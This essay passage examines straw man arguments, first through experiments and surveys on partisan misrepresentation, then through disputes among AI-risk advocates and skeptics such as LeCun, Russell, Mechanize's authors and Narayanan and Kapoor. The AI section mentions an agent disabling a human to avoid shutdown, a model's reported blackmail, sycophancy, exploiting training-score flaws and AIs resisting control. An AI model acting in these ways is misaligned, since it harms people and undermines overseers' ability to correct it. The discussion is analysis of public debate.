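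Schumann also reports that participants in the earlier experiments agreed less with speakers who used straw men, whereas Younis found no such drop. B always offered a separate argument, which may explain the difference because it gave readers a reason to side with B that had nothing to do with the distortion.

### Whether people excuse their own side

In *Fallacies and biases*, Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024) tested whether people catch an opponent's straw man but miss one from their own side. The 20 participants were left-wing and strongly interested in politics. Each read 30 short political exchanges, 20 of which ended in a straw man. Half of the straw men were left-wing and half right-wing. In one exchange, a speaker says we should do more to help refugees fleeing war and persecution. The other replies that we can't let "anyone and everyone" into the country without background checks.

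Participants were told to disregard their own views when rating the quality of each argument from 1 to 10, but they failed to do so. Left-wing replies averaged 7.09 without a straw man and 6.01 with one, while right-wing replies averaged 3.12 and 2.50. In the statistical analysis, a straw man lowered a reply's rating by 0.85 points, and being right-wing lowered it by 3.66. Left-wing replies with a straw man therefore scored far above right-wing replies without one. PsyPost's *people struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes three further experiments that reached the conclusion in its headline.

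The 0.85-point penalty is less reliable than it looks, because the replies with and without straw men came from different exchanges on different subjects. Some replies in the comparison group were also unfair, including one that told a supporter of abortion rights not to "use the gender card to justify murder". Younis avoided the problem of mismatched exchanges by changing only B's description of A.

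The researchers then asked the participants in interviews to explain each rating. Participants mentioned the distortion less than half the time, and no more often when the straw man was right-wing. Seremeta and colleagues had expected them to catch more of the right-wing ones. With only 20 participants, the study can't rule out a considerable bias. Its confidence interval extends from a fivefold difference in the odds of detection in one direction to nearly a twofold difference in the other.

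The interviews may also have undercounted what people noticed, since the interviewer never asked directly about misrepresentation. The researchers think this unlikely for the right-wing straw men, because participants who had given low marks had every reason to mention a fault they had seen. They suggest that people can sense something is wrong with an argument without being able to say what. That would complicate Oswald and Lewiński's theory, since a straw man could lose some of its force before anyone had consciously identified it. But the suggestion depends on the 0.85-point penalty, which could be due to the different subjects of the exchanges.

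### Misjudging opponents in good faith

In all these experiments the researchers wrote the distortions themselves, so the results don't show why people produce them. According to a University of Arizona open textbook, a speaker can create a straw man through a misunderstanding, but one who misrepresents arguments frequently is probably doing it on purpose. That inference is risky, because someone who misunderstands the other side will misdescribe it every time the subject comes up.

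In *The straw man effect* (2022), Michael Yeomans examined how well people can describe their opponents' arguments. He asked American partisans to write the most common arguments for and against the health-care law known as Obamacare, and rewarded them for doing it well. They had limited success both at imitating the other side and at telling imitations from genuine arguments. People who knew more about politics described their own side better, but not the other side.

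Yeomans's partisans misrepresented their opponents partly by making them too mild, since their imitations were generally less extreme than the real arguments. Even without exaggerating, a critic who does this may miss what the opponents care about most.

Other researchers have asked partisans about their opponents. In *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood reported that Americans thought 32 percent of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when about 6 percent were. They thought 38 percent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2 percent did. People also misjudged their own party, but by less. In 2019 More in Common published *The Perception Gap*, a survey in which Democrats and Republicans estimated that about 55 percent of their opponents held extreme views. By the survey's own measure, about 30 percent did.

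Errors like these could lead people to nutpick in good faith. Someone who believes that most of the other side is extreme will see nothing unfair in quoting an extremist. Such a critic would still be at fault by Caplan's test, but for being ignorant rather than dishonest.

Some of the error may have little to do with politics. In 2025 Brian Guay, Tyler Marghetis, Cara Wong and David Landy analysed about 100,000 estimates of the size of demographic groups in 22 countries. They found that people who are unsure of a proportion shift their guesses towards the middle of the scale, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. A guess of 55 percent could come from someone who has no idea and picks a number near half. Ahler and Sood had anticipated part of this objection, and argued from their own experiments that general trouble with numbers didn't explain the mistakes about parties.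 So uncertainty probably explains some of the overestimation, but not all of it.

Surveys of this kind also don't show that the people with the worst estimates use the most straw men. A Democrat can be badly wrong about Republican incomes and still report a Republican's argument about taxes correctly. Yeomans's study is more relevant because his participants had to produce arguments.

Johnson and Blair's three conditions for a straw man don't mention intent, so an honest misrepresentation can still meet them. Intent does affect how to respond, though. When Ahler and Sood gave partisans the true figures about the other party, the partisans came to see its supporters as less extreme. A critic who has made an honest mistake may also revise their view when corrected. A critic who accepts the correction and then repeats the distortion to another audience is no longer making an honest mistake.

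### Whether bad arguments protect people against good ones

Experiments can test Alexander's claim that demolishing a terrible argument inoculates an audience against better ones. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory. He thought a mild attack on a belief could prepare people for a serious one, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease.

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this on beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments against the belief along with refutations of them, while others read only arguments in its favour. All of them later read a stronger attack on the belief. Those who had read the refutations held on to the belief better, and they also resisted attacks that used arguments they had not seen refuted. In 2010, John Banas and Stephen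 Rains combined the results of dozens of inoculation studies. They also found that the treatment worked, with no significant difference in how well it protected against refuted arguments and new ones.

Alexander's account requires that refuting one argument also makes people more resistant to new ones. Otherwise, refuting a bad case for religion would not make a good one less persuasive. The experiments fit his account best when the audience already disagrees with the idea under attack. Atheists who watch someone refute creationism are in much the same position as McGuire's participants, because they see a challenge to their own view fail. Someone undecided about religion has no settled view to protect, so McGuire's experiments provide little evidence about how that person would react.

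A terrible argument may also be too weak to inoculate people against later attacks. McGuire believed that people have no reason to prepare a defence unless the first attack makes them feel that their belief is vulnerable. An argument that nobody could take seriously is unlikely to do that.

*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* reports an experiment that suggests the same thing. The researchers led some participants to think they had resisted a message by arguing against it. Those who had faced seemingly strong arguments were more certain of their attitudes afterwards (7.0 on average) than those who had faced seemingly weak ones (6.12). The two groups' ratings of how persuasive the message was differed by only half a point on a nine-point scale, so it isn't clear how different the arguments really seemed to them. Still, it makes sense that people learn little about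 the strength of their position from rebutting a weak argument.

This could make a fallacious weak man more effective than an honest attack on the same argument. When a critic presents a silly argument as the best available, the audience can think that their view has survived a serious test. They have little reason to feel secure if the critic admits that better arguments exist. Alexander expects harm even when critics admit that they are attacking only the fanatics, but the certainty result gives some reason to think the harm would be smaller in that case.

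Weak arguments can also make a strong one less persuasive even when no one criticizes them. In one study from *The paradox of argument strength*, people read arguments for building a railway. Those who saw one strong argument rated the project 3.75 on average, those who saw it with three weak ones rated it 3.47, and those who saw only the weak ones rated it 2.70. An earlier study in the same paper, on another topic, found that weak arguments added to the effect of the strong one. Even if the railway result is more typical, it concerns people who read good and bad arguments together, whereas the audience of a weak man sees only the bad ones and someone refuting them.

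None of these experiments directly tests a weak man or a hollow man. To test a weak man, researchers could have undecided people read an accurate refutation of a poor argument and tell half of them that better arguments exist. Everyone would then read one of the better arguments, and the researchers would measure whether those who weren't told resisted it more. To test a hollow man, they could attribute a foolish view to "some people" for one group of readers and to nobody for another, then ask both groups what they think of the real opponents.

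## Charges of strawmanning between AI-risk advocates and skeptics

AI-risk advocates, who argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, often say that skeptics misrepresent them, and some skeptics say the same of advocates. Readers can judge these complaints without settling how dangerous AI is, because whether a critic describes a view accurately doesn't depend on whether the view is correct. They do have to compare the critic's description with the original text, whereas researchers running an experiment already know which version of an argument is distorted because they wrote it.

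### LeCun and the drive to dominate

The science writer Tom Chivers has complained that Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, attacks arguments that AI-risk advocates don't make. The argument LeCun attacks most often concerns dominance. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people overestimate the threat of an AI takeover because they "conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance". They reasoned that evolution gave some animals that drive, but AI never evolved. In a 2023 tweet, LeCun called equating intelligence with that drive "the main fallacy of the whole debate about AI existential risk".

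The advocates' usual argument doesn't equate intelligence with a drive to dominate. A commenter named Elliot Olds told LeCun this when he shared the 2019 article online, in a thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Olds pointed out that power and survival are useful for almost any goal. For example, an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist being shut down, because it couldn't make money afterwards.

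The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a minimal mathematical version in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off first, but the agent has a button that switches off the human. The agent's best strategy includes pressing the button, even though nobody programmed it to seek power.

LeCun then restated this argument accurately and answered it. He said that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself after delivering the coffee, that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and that they could add more as problems appeared. He insisted that he understood the argument and thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world".

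Chivers's complaint is therefore fair as a criticism of the tweet, but not of everything LeCun has said. By 2023 LeCun had known for at least four years that advocates relied on a different argument, yet he told readers that the main mistake in the debate was one that Olds and Russell hadn't made. He did reply to their argument by adding that people would design AI to be subservient, but someone who read only the tweet wouldn't have learned what that argument was.

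LeCun may have been talking to the public. Many people imagine that a clever machine would want to rule, and he has often mentioned the films that encourage this belief. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes an early, half-joking post in which LeCun compared "Terminator style" robots to a car built without brakes. According to a news report quoted in *AI, domination, and moral character*, he told the *Financial Times* that fears of extinction are "preposterous" and based more on science fiction than reality.

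The view LeCun attacks is then widely held, so he hasn't invented an opponent. He is entitled to answer it for the same reason that Paulos could answer the popular version of the cosmological argument. But he concluded that the danger itself is small, not just that the public is confused, and to support that he also needed to answer the argument about coffee.

The popular view has also held up better than many advocates expected. Language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing have acquired some humanlike traits. This makes the popular view more worth answering, but it doesn't affect whether LeCun described the advocates correctly in 2019 or 2023.

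LeCun complained in turn that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair* for supposedly not understanding the coffee argument. That exaggerated the insult, since in the passage LeCun pasted in the thread, Russell doesn't use the word but says that people had explained the point to him "in very simple terms". LeCun was right to object, though, because his replies show that he understood the argument.

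Later in the thread Russell distorted LeCun's position in turn. He wrote that, according to LeCun, only "extremely stupid" designers would give a super-powerful machine the wrong objective. He then pointed out that Facebook had done that when it maximized clicks, and added "QED". But LeCun had meant a machine that was superintelligent as well as powerful, and designers who included no safeguards and no means of correction. Facebook had corrected its objective, as LeCun said designers should be able to. The example does count against LeCun's remark that simple additions to the objective would make such behaviour "easily avoidable", which Russell could have quoted instead.

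### Mechanize and the canonical book

LeCun never explained which advocates he had in mind. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They want to reply but find "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", so they choose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the nearest thing to a canonical case.

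In their summary, the book's thesis is that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The passage they quote from the book supports this summary. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

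Other parts of the essay are less careful. Barnett and colleagues complain that the book is more an extended metaphor than an argument and that its premises are unclear. A reader who signs as S.K. annotated the essay line by line and answered this complaint by restating the book chapter by chapter. In S.K.'s summary, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers can't yet tell from a model's inner workings why it acts as it does, and that training produces goals that at best correlate with what was rewarded. They argue that those goals are hard to predict and unlikely to include human flourishing, so a superintelligent AI would come into conflict with humanity and win. S.K. sympathizes with the book and may have made its argument clearer than it is. But Barnett and colleagues also summarized it clearly, which suggests that the premises aren't so hard to find.

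They also write that Yudkowsky and Soares "present no evidence for their theory". But earlier they list six kinds of evidence from the book's online appendix, including blackmail by the model Claude Opus 4 and antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok. They argue that such behaviour is human rather than alien and so supports the opposite conclusion. That may be a good objection, but Yudkowsky and Soares did present evidence.

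The worst distortion concerns friendly chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendly words are "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because many goals could make it enjoy playing a friendly role in some situations. Barnett and colleagues compare this view to suspecting that a coworker who brings in cookies is plotting to poison the office, and then imagine AIs "secretly harboring malicious motives".

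Nothing in the quoted passage requires malice or a plot. A closer comparison would be a coworker who bakes because she enjoys praise, and whose colleagues don't know how she would behave if she ran the company. Barnett and colleagues had already reported correctly that the AIs in the book kill people as a side effect. They could have left out the comparison to a poisoner and still asked for specific evidence that friendly AIs will turn out badly.

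When someone reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, two readers disagreed about whether it had answered the right argument. One of them, Tristan, was fairly convinced by the case for AI doom but thought the book the essay responded to made it badly. He called alien preferences a red herring, since a single superintelligent human would be dangerous too, and said an AI would be dangerous if its goals merely differed from what humanity collectively wants. He wrote that a book review could ignore this version of the argument, but that Barnett and colleagues had set out to answer a community with no standard text, so they should have looked at several texts and answered the best argument in them.

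Yarrow Bouchard replied that there is "a fine line between steelmanning people's views and creating new views". Yudkowsky and Soares rely on alien preferences in their argument and would strongly object to dropping them, so a version without them would no longer be theirs. Bouchard also thought it reasonable to treat a carefully written new book as its authors' best statement of their views, but agreed that refuting the book wouldn't refute the AI safety community as a whole.

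Bouchard is right that crediting Yudkowsky and Soares with Tristan's version would be an iron man. But Tristan didn't invent that version, which he said appears in *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among other places. Barnett and colleagues could have answered it without improving anybody's argument by quoting Bostrom as well.

Some of the essay's objections reach further beyond the book than others. If AIs misbehave in human ways, that undermines the claim that their motives will be alien, but not Tristan's version, which doesn't need alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that safety methods have to work on the first try, because nobody can test them on an AI strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through intermediate stages in which, much like Microsoft today, it can resist some control but can't take over the world. People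 could then find and fix problems along the way. If that is correct, it counts against anyone who thinks humanity gets only one try, including people who haven't read the book.

The essay isn't a simple weak man, because Barnett and colleagues admit that the community has no single text and mostly confine their conclusions to Yudkowsky and Soares. Near the end, though, they make a broader claim about AI risk in general, that the most plausible future risks are those with "direct precedents in existing AI systems", such as flattering users or exploiting flaws in how trainers score a model. To support this claim, they would also have had to answer the other arguments for catastrophe.

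### What "normal technology" means

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. To prevent a misreading, they begin by stating that to view AI as normal "is not to understate its impact", and they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent.

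Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers misunderstood their view. Their central claim is that a long chain of causes lies between a more capable AI and its effects on society, which gives people many chances to shape those effects. They call this claim "almost tautological". They think the effects will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them new supporters. They deny that they are AI skeptics, that their message is "nothing to see here", and that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They admit that the word "normal" may have caused some of the confusion.

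*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who helped write the rival forecast *AI 2027*, answered that evolution on the African savannah never pushed people to become the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accuse anyone of a straw man, but they say that Alexander's reply, though in good faith, "mostly talks past us".

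Narayanan and Kapoor object that they devoted a section to arguing that biology doesn't fix human ability, because people improve with training, data and tools, including AI. Their complaint is justified as far as the quoted passages go. But they then ask whether Alexander thinks they meant that a time-travelling savannah-dweller could predict elections. Alexander hadn't suggested anything like that, and they concede that he too said human performance isn't fixed.

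*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a blog post written about a year after the original essay, is a good test of their complaints. It quotes Narayanan and Kapoor at length and acknowledges that they don't think they understate AI's impact, then argues that they understate it anyway. This treats their disclaimer fairly, because the post reports their view before disputing it, and people can be wrong about what their own arguments imply.

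The blogger is less fair about capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor say they accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. The blogger answers, "I believe they don't", mainly because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI not to beat humans at forecasting and persuasion. The blogger could reasonably have asked how the two statements fit together. They do if trained people with good tools are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's view of forecasting. By Walton's standard, the blogger should have held them to what they wrote, not to a guess about what they privately believe.

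The blogger also says both predictions are already being falsified, but some of the evidence concerns easier tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion was limited to getting people "to act against their own self-interest". The blogger cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, usually out-argued humans in debates, but a person who changes their mind in a debate hasn't necessarily acted against their own interests. The suicides the blogger links to chatbots are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor meant, although they don't show whether a skilled human manipulator would have been less persuasive.

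The blogger reports that language models forecast better than the median member of the public but still worse than the best human forecasters, whom they may match by mid-2027. Matching them would not contradict the prediction, which was that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly when they work in teams.

Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "normal". The blogger grants that Narayanan and Kapoor might be "completely right about diffusion", or how quickly people adopt AI, but says this is irrelevant to whether AI is normal, because a slow change could still alter what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that they never meant to classify AI, and that they had said so in the guide months earlier. The blogger's reading of the original essay is still plausible, since the title suggests it and the essay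 emphasizes continuity with the past. The blogger's fault is better described as overlooking a published clarification than as strawmanning.

Critics can also object to the word "normal" without misreading anyone. Watters (2026), a writer hostile to AI in education, criticizes it from the opposite side in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. She quotes the disclaimer about electricity and the internet in full before discussing the word's rhetorical effect.

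Narayanan and Kapoor have described their own opponents less carefully. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) again deny that they belittle AI. They call it transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They then place everyone on a chart with one axis for taking AI's potential seriously and another for taking seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and clinical trials. They put their own organization in the corner for those who take both seriously.

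Another corner is "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will transform society by obliterating the bottlenecks. They say many AI chief executives express this view, and they link to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, as an example. Amodei did predict that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. But he also discussed at length what would hold AI back, including slow experiments, scarce data and human institutions, and he thought these limits would prevent even faster progress. He may have underestimated them, but he didn't say superintelligence would obliterate them.

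Kapoor and colleagues add that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share the determinist view, because these critics focus on slowing improvements in capabilities. They don't name any of them. But someone who takes bottlenecks very seriously might want to slow AI down precisely because institutions adapt slowly. Kapoor and colleagues also name no one in the opposite corner, which is for people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Such people probably exist, but readers can't check whether the description fits them.

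### Attempts at fair reconstruction

In the 2019 thread, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio interrupted the argument to summarize it. He said LeCun and Zador thought it would be stupid to build a drive for dominance into AI. Russell replied that dangerous behaviour could arise without one, from goals that were slightly wrong. LeCun and Zador answered that designers would add rules to protect people, and Russell doubted that anyone could specify the rules completely. Bengio wasn't sure what Russell had meant by a remark about the National Rifle Association, and said he was inferring the meaning.

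Zador agreed with much of the summary. LeCun wanted it to say that designing objectives for superhuman entities is an old problem, which societies already handle with laws for companies and governments. He also wanted it to compare his proposed defensive AIs to police rather than soldiers. This exchange was close to what Rapoport recommended, since the people described could correct the description. Bengio also suggested that the real disagreement might be that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of getting AI's goals right, while Russell wouldn't. The figure was Bengio's guess, but it was more useful to argue about than whether robots have instincts.

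Bengio and LeCun met again in June 2023 at the Munk Debate in Toronto, where agreed summaries get less attention because an audience votes on the winner. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The physicist Max Tegmark joined Bengio in favour, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell joined LeCun against. LeCun argued that there was no such threat because people would solve the problem, while his opponents wanted people to recognize the threat so that they would solve it.

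LeCun's comparison with cars shows how the two sides could agree on more than they seemed to. A car without brakes is dangerous, but people who all expect the manufacturer to fit brakes may differ on whether to call the design a threat. The two sides would still disagree about how hard the brakes are to build, but that question was outside the motion.

Mitchell denied that AI posed an existential threat in the foreseeable future, but she also argued that talk of one distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. That could be true even if the threat is real, so it wasn't a reason to vote against the motion. It is a serious argument about what people should pay attention to, and Torben Swoboda and colleagues (2025) treat it as one in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They observe that skeptics' arguments appear mostly in the popular media and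 have received little rigorous academic attention. They reconstruct and assess three of them: that talk of existential risk is a distraction, that the danger comes from human failings and not from AI itself, and that people will have many opportunities to intervene before a catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues' point about intermediate stages belongs with the third.

Anyone who reconstructs a newspaper argument has to supply premises that its author left out, and so risks creating an iron man or a straw man. Stating those premises openly reduces the risk. The argument from distraction, for example, assumes that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms. If this premise is stated, Mitchell can say whether she accepts it, and researchers can test it.
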